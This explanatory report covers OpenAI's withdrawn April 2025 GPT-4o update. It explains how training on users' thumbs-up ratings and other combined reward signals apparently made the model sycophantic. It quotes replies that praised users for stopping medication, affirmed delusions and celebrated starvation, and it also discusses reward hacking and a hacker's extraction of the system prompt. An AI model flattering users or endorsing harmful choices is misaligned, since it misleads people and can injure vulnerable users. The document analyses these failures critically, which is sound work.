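# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and training on users' thumbs-up feedback

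## How ChatGPT is trained on ratings, and what sycophancy means

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and by April 2025 about 500 million people used it each week. Its default language model was then GPT-4o. In late April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed harmful choices, a fault usually called sycophancy, and withdrew it within days. The company blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Judging that explanation requires understanding how ratings are used to train a model and how sycophancy differs from ordinary agreement.

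### From text predictor to assistant

Engineers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they adjust the model on an enormous body of writing until it can continue a passage plausibly. The resulting base model is not much use in conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model that received the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then rambled on about executive orders, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

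That further training is called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about the withdrawn update, outlines the company's version. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on example responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each kind of score is a reward signal. OpenAI uses several at once to measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them.

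In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI shipped five major updates to it aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff typically tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model.

Because there are several signals, their relative weights matter as much as the signals do. OpenAI did not give its weights in the post, but researchers at Meta published theirs for a similar system in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then trained further models with a third signal, for users' approval, at a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight doesn't change. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but its share of the total fell from 70% to about 54% in the model with the most weight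 on approval.

### Where the scores come from

Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could supply by hand, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how people would rate a response. Using its scores to train a language model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

OpenAI set out the standard recipe before ChatGPT existed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, as labelers. For some 33,000 prompts the researchers collected rankings, showing a labeler between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r, and the researchers fitted it so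 that differences between these numbers matched the labelers' choices. The formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, labelers should be equally likely to prefer either one. They should prefer a response that is one point ahead about 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead about 88% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so labelers don't have to say how good an answer is in absolute terms. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

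A reward model of this kind learns what labelers prefer, which is not always what is right. Any two of the contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Labelers work under instructions and time pressure, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident but wrong answer.

### What a thumbs-up records

ChatGPT shows a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each of its answers. The resulting ratings, called user feedback, are a different kind of evidence from the comparisons made by paid labelers.

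Users rarely rate responses. Han and colleagues worked with heart reactions, which users of Meta's chatbot left on about 0.1% of messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covered nine weeks of usage in which programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns with a coding assistant, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (2026) sampled 40,000 dialogue sessions and found 65 explicit dislikes, along with more than 10,000 cases of users repeating themselves. Most of the time, it seems, dissatisfied users don't press the dislike button.

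The few users who press the thumbs-up button are more likely to do so at certain points in a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper by Meta's engineers on training chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to give it once they had a concrete answer. They also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, during thanks and goodbyes, when flattery is common. A reward model trained on such data can learn to favor long answers and warm farewells without learning much about quality.

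A thumbs-up is also binary, and it concerns only one answer. A labeler who ranks two answers has seen both, but a user who likes an answer has usually seen no other and may have liked a different one better. To turn this signal into a reward, Han and colleagues assembled a million responses, marked each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and trained a model to estimate the probability of a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of 1s to a tenth of the data. The 0s include both answers that annoyed people and answers nobody bothered to rate. OpenAI did not explain in its posts about the rollback how it converted thumbs into a reward, so Meta's method is only a guide to how this can be done.

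With thumbs buttons, the person rating a response is always the one who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their labelers had not written the prompts and might misread what the writer wanted. Users know what they meant, and Han and colleagues argued for user feedback because paid annotators following guidelines may not share users' priorities. But users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who pastes in her own business plan knows what she hopes to hear, and has more reason than a stranger to prefer the kinder of two critiques. Lambert's list of open research questions includes one, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether people should be kept from rating responses to their own prompts to avoid sycophancy.

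Finally, users usually rate a response right away. The owner of the business plan can press thumbs-up seconds after reading that the plan is brilliant. It will take months to find out whether that was good advice, and few people will go back then to change their rating.

User ratings still have some value. OpenAI thinks a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is plausible, and a company that ignored its users' complaints would build worse products. Problems arise when training gives the ratings too much weight.

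### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A thumbs-up is a proxy for whether an answer helped, which a company cannot measure directly. Proxies work tolerably well while people only observe them, but Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, some teachers will drill pupils for the test, and scores will rise faster than learning does.

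Reinforcement learning is very effective at raising the score it trains on, even when a higher score no longer means a better model. Lambert describes an experiment from the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split a set of preference judgments in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and used the second only to check the results. Both scores rose together at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. By then, the language model was exploiting peculiarities of the first reward model. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve its purpose. How far it goes depends on optimization pressure, or how hard training pushes toward high scores. Lambert considers some reward hacking unavoidable in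 RLHF, because a learned reward is only an approximation.

So developers need checks that do not depend on the reward. Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which score the new model on fixed sets of test prompts without live users, and separate safety tests. Staff also talk to the model to form an impression of it, which the company calls a vibe check. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing ratings and behavior across versions. The ratings include thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, so a model that has learned to get thumbs-up through flattery will do better on this part of the test. The A/B test also uses side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but these too reflect what users like, at least in the short run.

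### What counts as sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" comes from a Greek compound of "fig" and "reveal", and it came to mean servile or insincere flattery to gain an advantage. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that this older sense presumes a person with motives. Applied to a chatbot, the term covers agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else, whether or not the chatbot has a motive.

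Research on sycophancy began with factual agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts its history with observations that models repeated users' preferred answers back to them, then gives a definition from Sharma and colleagues that became popular, in which sycophantic responses match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. This form is the easiest to test because there is an answer key. A second form is flattery, as when a chatbot calls a mediocre poem superb. A third is validation of a person's choices and feelings. Cheng and colleagues, whose work *PARROT* (2025) reviews, broadened the subject in this direction to include accepting the user's framing of a problem and taking the user's side in moral questions. OpenAI's description of its April update also fits this third form, since it listed validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattery.

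*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise are separate behaviors inside the model. If that is right, a developer who tests whether a chatbot endorses false claims may learn little about whether it overpraises users.

A chatbot can agree with a user without being sycophantic. Suppose one user writes that the capital of Australia is Canberra, another writes that it is Sydney, and the chatbot tells both that they are right. The first reply is correct. The second may be sycophantic, but only if the chatbot would have answered Canberra to a neutral question; otherwise it is ignorance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* includes this check in its method. Agreeing with a user's decision can also be appropriate. Someone who has decided to see a doctor about chest pain deserves encouragement, and a chatbot that argued with her to avoid seeming sycophantic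 would be doing harm.

Changes of mind are harder to classify. Many tests count how often a model switches its answer after a user objects, but *BASIL* (2025) argues that the switch may be rational, since an objection can contain real evidence. Questions about feelings and life choices often have no correct answer to check against, so someone has to judge what the user's interests were, and reasonable people will differ. Batzner and colleagues identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticized the field for not checking any of them against what people perceive as sycophantic. Because the measures differ, figures from different studies are often not comparable.

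### What OpenAI's own rules asked for

OpenAI had taken a position on sycophancy before the April update, in its Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version in May 2024, listed default behaviors covering objectivity, kindness and the expression of uncertainty, but not sycophancy. In the new version of 12 February 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", on the ground that the assistant exists to help users and that flattery erodes trust. Under this section, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases it. A model may sympathize with a user's opinion but should not change its stance just to agree. When users want a critique of their work, it should behave like "a firm sounding board" and not dole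 out praise.

In its worked examples, OpenAI evidently counts more than agreement as sycophancy. In one, a user shares a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room at half past ten. OpenAI marks even a warm, fairly specific compliment as a violation because it doesn't mention that the poem ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. In another, a user offers a definition of the electoral college and says the definition seems kind of bad. OpenAI labels the reply that contradicts the user and calls the definition great as sycophantic.

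In February OpenAI still allowed the assistant to tell white lies where good conversation required them, but the 11 April version of its *Model Spec* (2025), in force when the update shipped, ruled them out. That version also compared the assistant to a conscientious employee, who does not say yes to everything. The assistant may politely push back when a request runs against the user's best interests, but it leaves the final decision to the user.

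These were statements of intent. The sycophancy rule was a default that users and developers could explicitly override, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In February the company had said it was collecting difficult prompts to test how well models followed each principle. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the rollback, explained that the company was also using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models to apply those principles, so models were taught the rule against flattery partly through users' approval of their responses.

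## The update and its withdrawal, 24 April to 2 May 2025

### Launch and first complaints

OpenAI began rolling out the April update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update replaced a version of GPT-4o from 27 March. Anyone who had not picked another model from ChatGPT's menu got the new version automatically.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the update on X on Friday, writing that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called it "super engaging" and asked for feedback, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). Neither post listed the changes. A short entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes" meant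 to make the model more proactive in conversation. Nothing in the entry suggests that the chatbot would start praising excessively. A week later, OpenAI conceded that the notes gave too little information and explained that it had expected a fairly subtle update.

Complaints reached Altman the same day. A user on X wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). The rollout had only just finished when the user wrote this on Friday, so "lately" probably referred to the March version too. By Saturday, The Decoder (2025) had quoted Altman admitting that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heaping on praise).

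Over the weekend people posted many screenshots on X and Reddit. One X user, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), called GPT-4o the most misaligned model anyone had released and asked when OpenAI would shut it down. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for three days during a boardroom fight in 2023, warned that models tuned to please people at all costs were dangerous. On Sunday 27 April Altman posted again, saying "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He added that the new versions also had some very good parts, and that fixes would arrive that day and through the week.

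### What ChatGPT told people

Most of the famous replies came from people who were testing the model or joking with it, so it matters who typed each prompt and why. Screenshots are also a biased sample because people share the striking ones. A screenshot may not show the user's earlier messages or which custom instructions were on.

The mildest example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". ChatGPT was much more enthusiastic about a Reddit user's plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. It called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it (VentureBeat, 2025).

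Another user joked about the trolley problem, the puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley, claiming to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT answered that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment" and that the choice wasn't wrong, just revealing (CNN, 2025). This reply is mostly harmless, because a chatbot that plays along with an obvious joke isn't misleading anybody. A test by the writer Josh Whiton is better evidence of sycophancy. He asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English, and ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145, above at least 98% of people. VentureBeat (2025) published that exchange on 28 April, along with some much darker ones.

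In one of these, the X account AISafetyMemes posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing their relatives were sending radio signals through the walls. A doctor would recognize these as signs of possible psychosis. ChatGPT wrote "good for you", praised the user's strength and courage, and said it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". It did not suggest talking to a doctor in the reply as VentureBeat printed it.

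A shorter exchange on the same theme got more press. A user told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening, and it replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." In the BBC report *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken traced the reply to a Reddit user who described it as endorsing a real decision to stop. OpenAI declined to comment on the case. None of the coverage establishes whether the person had stopped taking anything, so the exchange could have been ordinary use or a test.

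Bloomberg reported probably the most dangerous reply, and the education company DeepLearning.AI retold it in its newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025). Someone feigning an eating disorder wrote that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate that state. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". The reply did what the user asked, but it still fits the definition of sycophancy because a person who really was starving would have needed something else.

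Several accounts describe less alarming replies in ordinary use. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) writes that when she asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer" and praised her instincts. She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Another user told ChatGPT that a vase reminded him of a Josef Sudek photograph, and it called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". VentureBeat quoted an X user whose nontechnical sister had complained of constant validation and was finding the chatbot hard to trust. It also quoted a Reddit user who said that a friend had been asking the chatbot for relationship advice, and that it now confirmed the friend's every negative thought and recommended breaking up. This secondhand account is the nearest thing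 in the early coverage to a harmful reply in a sincere conversation.

A BGR reporter who used ChatGPT briefly that weekend saw no sycophancy in his own conversations (*The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*).

Accounts from ordinary use suggest that overpraise was widespread, while most of the reported replies that could have injured someone went to people testing the model. These tests are still relevant because a model has only the text to go on and cannot tell a feigned eating disorder from a real one described in the same words. Someone who meant those words could have received the same reply. The tests don't show how often such replies occurred in ordinary use.

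The rate matters because ChatGPT had so many users. OpenAI cited 500 million weekly users on 29 April, but that figure included people who had chosen other models, and OpenAI did not say in either of its posts how many people had talked to the April update. If only one weekly user in 100,000 had received a reply like the one about hunger, that would have been 5,000 people.

### The system prompt change

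OpenAI's first fix, late on Sunday night, was to edit ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. McLaughlin announced the change on Monday, writing that OpenAI had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had now "found an antidote".

OpenAI did not publish the two system prompts, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted them. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). In the original, OpenAI instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the conversation, and added, "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI replaced those lines with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid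 ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." The new text also called for professionalism and "grounded honesty".

Leaked prompts need care because a model asked for its instructions will sometimes make them up. In *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025), a transcript from 6 May, the user labels one of the model's early answers as simulated before getting what looks like the real text. That text includes the words "Engage warmly yet honestly", which matches Pliny's version from a week earlier. The original wording also looks reliable, because pliny (2025) saved it in *ChatGPT_4o_04-25-2025.txt* on the evening of 25 April, before there was any scandal.

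The line about matching the user's vibe did not cause the whole problem, although McLaughlin's post encouraged that reading. Nearly the same line appears in *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* (2025), a copy of the prompt for two other OpenAI models from more than a week before the update. Willison later added a correction to his post, saying OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the company could restore the older model.

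The two fixes change different things. A language model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and from the text it is given to read. A new system prompt changes only the text, so the company can quickly apply it to every conversation without retraining or replacing the model, and can reverse it just as easily if it causes problems. OpenAI said the Sunday edit reduced much of the harm quickly.

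But the tendency from training is still in the weights, and the new sentence has to counteract it in every reply. An instruction to avoid flattery may well remove the "genius" and the "game-changer", but it is less likely to stop a model from endorsing a bad decision in a sober tone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar point to Goldman, that a company that tells a model not to be sycophantic may end up teaching it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, gave the company's view in a Reddit question-and-answer session after the rollback. She considered system prompts too blunt a tool to steer something as nuanced as disagreeing gracefully, and OpenAI was relying more on changes in training.

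Replacing the model with the older one swaps the weights, which removes everything the update's training had added, including the improvements. It also takes longer, and it cannot make the chatbot less sycophantic than the older model was.

### The rollback

On Monday 28 April the teams that worked on ChatGPT gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call an impromptu war room. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking they needed to solve the problem "frickin' quickly". OpenAI started the full rollback that day. It took around 24 hours, which the company said was to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

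On Tuesday 29 April, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). Engadget reported that everyone was on the older version by late Tuesday. The April update had therefore run at full scale with its original instructions for a little over two days, from Friday to Sunday night, and with the revised ones for another day or two while OpenAI withdrew it.

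The company also published its first explanation that Tuesday. It wrote that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and that the resulting replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It said one default personality could not suit everyone and promised users more control, including a choice of several defaults. Altman had already told a user who wanted the old personality back that OpenAI would eventually have to offer "multiple options".

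### Which version came back

OpenAI's posts don't name the restored model, and later accounts disagree about which version it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the version from late March, known inside the company as GG. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI restored the March version. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and said in its 29 April release notes that it had reversed "the most recent update". The same notes list GPT-4o updates on 20 November 2024, 29 January 2025, 27 March and 25 April, so the version before April's was the March one. A return to November would have undone three updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI went back no further than March because it did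 not want to lose that update's gains in math, science and coding. The newsletter cites no source for its claim. The confusion may have come from the names, since the November version had a date in its name, while OpenAI gave developers the March version as chatgpt-4o-latest and had only promised a dated release.

The difference matters because Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also covered the March version. OpenAI called the restored model more balanced than the April update, which doesn't establish how sycophantic it still was. Users were also now talking to the March model with instructions it hadn't had in early April. The transcript of 6 May shows that OpenAI kept at least part of the emergency wording in the system prompt after the rollback.

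Anna Stewart, a CNN reporter, asked the restored chatbot whether it thought she was a god. It said there might be metaphorical senses to explore, but that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". According to Nolan, during the weekend of the update the chatbot had told a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, "That's incredibly powerful". Stewart asked a question while the earlier user made a declaration, which limits what the contrast shows.

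Some people missed the April personality. In her Reddit session, Jang acknowledged that some users had liked its outgoing, emoji-filled manner and found it useful for brainstorming and design, though others thought it cringeworthy.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a second, much longer post. In it, the company gave the dates of the rollout and rollback, confirmed that ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic was running on the earlier version, and replaced its short explanation about feedback with an account of several training changes acting together.

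## What OpenAI and its employees said went wrong

### Two explanations in four days

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI gave a single cause. It wrote that while adjusting GPT-4o's default personality to make it feel more intuitive, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this account, OpenAI relied too heavily on immediate ratings, which reward praise that users might be sick of within a month. Employees gave much the same explanation that week. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, blamed short-term feedback in a post on X. Jang told Reddit users that excessive praise can emerge when a team gives too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up, and called this a mistake.

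Willison found OpenAI's first post "relatively thin". The second, on 2 May, was more specific and more complicated. OpenAI said that the April update combined changes meant to improve the use of user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among other things, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal was. It may have been a reward model that predicts the judgments of paid labelers, as is standard, but that is a guess.

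The two explanations are compatible, but they identify different mistakes. If the problem was relying on short-term ratings, OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing and should measure satisfaction later. If the problem was how the reward signals were balanced, the same ratings might have been harmless alongside a stronger primary signal. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, leaned toward the second explanation on the company's podcast that July (OpenAI, 2025). He described a "very complicated mix of reward models" and said that training a model to get more thumbs-up can make it more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly".

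OpenAI hedged nearly every step of its longer explanation. It called the explanation an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". It said user feedback "can sometimes" favor agreeable answers and was "likely amplifying" the shift, which is a weaker claim than that feedback caused it. Later accounts tend to omit these hedges. For example, Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) says OpenAI acknowledged that the thumbs signal degraded the model's safety behavior, a stronger claim than the company made.

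One of Jang's remarks has also changed meaning in the retelling. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes her as admitting that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. VentureBeat, reporting on the same Reddit session, says she was describing earlier efforts to stop models from making things up, which had left them hedging compulsively. The quotation is therefore poor evidence about the role of thumbs-up feedback.

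OpenAI said it had seen memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Willison, who had been suspicious of the feature for some time, concluded that it might have contributed but was not definitely the cause. Memory could plausibly contribute, since it gives the model more of the user's beliefs to agree with. Testing this would require a controlled comparison of the same model with and without long memory. Georgetown Law (2025) asked AI companies in November 2025 to run such experiments and publish the results.

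### Users' approval before April

The two posts seem to differ on whether training on thumbs ratings was new. On 29 April, OpenAI described the ratings as something it already used to teach its models. On 2 May, it wrote that the April update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had earlier used the ratings another way, such as to pick example conversations for fine-tuning or as part of the data for an existing reward model, and only gave them their own reward in April. Or OpenAI may have described the April update loosely in the first post, as if it were standing practice. Willison read the second post as meaning that thumbs data had never before influenced the model in this way, and was surprised because OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years.

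Employees' accounts suggest that OpenAI had been training GPT-4o from the start on a form of user approval other than thumbs-up ratings. The details come from the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) and the version reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). ChatGPT sometimes showed users two answers and asked which was better. It did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

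Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers to the same question. One person who had worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the effect on daily use was "like a 'wow' bump". Engineers therefore kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

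These choices have most of the weaknesses of a thumbs-up, although the user has seen an alternative. If the Journal's sources are right, GPT-4o was already learning from users' approval long before the April update, and the thumbs reward increased that approval's influence on training.

OpenAI's explanation does not cover the March version, which Altman considered sycophantic too, as did Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The reward that OpenAI introduced in April may well explain why the April update was worse than the March version, but it cannot explain flattery in March. Training on head-to-head choices could explain the earlier flattery, but so could many other changes that OpenAI has not described.

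### How harmless changes can add up

OpenAI claimed that several changes combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic, though none did so alone. This can happen whenever a developer adds up several rewards, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a company uses only two signals, a primary reward and a user signal that tracks approval, and scores each response by their weighted average. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An answer that points out the flaw scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the user signal. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal has a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

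$$\text{correcting} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

$$\text{flattering} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The two are equal when 0.8*w* = 0.3, or *w* = 37.5%. Training favors the correcting answer below that share and the flattering answer above it.

| User signal's share | Correcting answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | Correcting |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 | Correcting |
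| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | Neither |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |

Suppose the user signal starts with no weight, and two teams each propose a change that adds 20 percentage points to its share. Each team tests its change alone, finds that the correcting answer still scores a comfortable 0.14 higher than the flattering one, and reports no problem. The company then ships both changes, which brings the share to 40%, and the flattering answer now scores higher.

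The winning margin is only 0.02, but reinforcement learning can act on a small margin if it recurs over many thousands of responses. A real model wouldn't flip all at once, because the tipping point differs from prompt to prompt. It might be an 80% weight on the user signal for an arithmetic question, where a wrong answer scores much lower on the primary reward, and 10% for a request to comment on somebody's poem. As that weight increases, the model would flip in more kinds of conversation, probably starting with those that have no right answer.

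Memory and fresher data are not obviously forms of user approval, so it's less clear how they could have weakened the primary reward. They need not have changed any weights. In general the tipping point is

$$w^* = \frac{a}{a + b}$$

where *a* is the correcting answer's lead on the primary reward and *b* is the flattering answer's lead on the user signal. In the example *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5. Imagine that new training data leads the model to write in a style that the primary reward model judges less well, so that it now scores the flattering answer at 0.7 and *a* shrinks to 0.1. The tipping point drops to about 17%. A user signal with a 20% share, which was harmless before, is now enough for flattery to win.

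In this second version, the fault appears only when both changes are present. The correcting answer still leads by 0.1 without the user signal and by 0.14 without the new data, so neither change can be singled out as the cause. If something like this happened in April, "the thumbs reward did it" and "it was a combination" are both fair descriptions, and the thumbs reward is the part that pushed toward flattery.

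The example also suggests why testing changes one at a time is risky. No company will test every combination, since ten changes can be switched on or off in 1,024 ways. But OpenAI only needed to test the combination it was going to release, and it did so with several kinds of check.

### What the checks measured

The offline evaluations covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. According to OpenAI, they "generally looked good", especially those that tested behavior. But none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. A model can start overpraising business plans without getting worse at solving equations, and a fixed set of prompts only catches faults that its writers thought to test for.

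Before the update, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and had researchers studying related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance. None of that work was part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff were still building tests for sycophancy when the update shipped, and that some experts were astounded to learn OpenAI had no such test in place, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

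OpenAI could block a release over its safety evaluations, but these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone who wants help with an attack. A person whom ChatGPT congratulates on stopping her medication isn't malicious, and the harm falls on her. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health, but it has not said how the April update did on these tests. Such questions may not detect sycophancy anyway, because a model can correctly answer "is it safe to stop taking this drug?" and still applaud a user who announces that she has stopped. OpenAI had some measures of hallucination and deception, but it used them more to follow overall progress than to stop a launch.

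For frontier models and risky new products, OpenAI also tests for catastrophic misuse and brings in red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave. It did not say whether it did either for the April update, and it may well have skipped both because it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

Georgetown Law places the launch within a wider decline in safety work at OpenAI, citing a Financial Times report of 10 April 2025 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. This background is relevant, but more testing for malicious use would not have revealed the flattery. A longer period of hands-on testing might have, although the people who did that testing had already noticed that something was wrong.

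### What the testers noticed

Accounts of the internal hands-on testing differ. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in it. The company said some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some indicated that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The post gives the impression that a few people felt uneasy but couldn't say why.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the New York Times that the candidate that became the April update, known inside the company as HH, went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told them that the team had judged HH to be off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

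These accounts may be compatible. A Slack discussion is not a formal flag, and the testers who wrote up the official results may not have been the people in the channel. "Tone and style" could also be someone's summary of a complaint about over-the-top language. Still, over-the-top validation is sycophancy under any ordinary definition, and a team that opened a channel about sycophancy was already using that word for the problem. OpenAI's account makes the missed warning seem weaker than the employees' account does. The employees had an interest in appearing to have been right, and most of what they told the Times cannot be checked, but three of them gave the same detail.

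### How HH won

The remaining check was the A/B test, in which HH did very well. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, aiming for improvements in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The engineers chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave them to some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

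OpenAI has published less about its A/B tests. It said only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and that the tests lacked the right signals to show in enough detail how the model was doing on sycophancy. The tests probably measured what they were supposed to measure. On the podcast, Chen said that a small fraction of power users had flagged the flattery and that many ordinary users hadn't noticed it. If he is right, the tests accurately measured what ordinary users felt, and the mistake was to treat their liking the model as proof that it was good for them.

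The daily-return result also weakens OpenAI's first explanation, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Coming back the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, and HH did better on that too. A test of a few weeks might still miss the point when people tire of praise. But some people may not tire of it, and for them a longer test would only have made HH look better.

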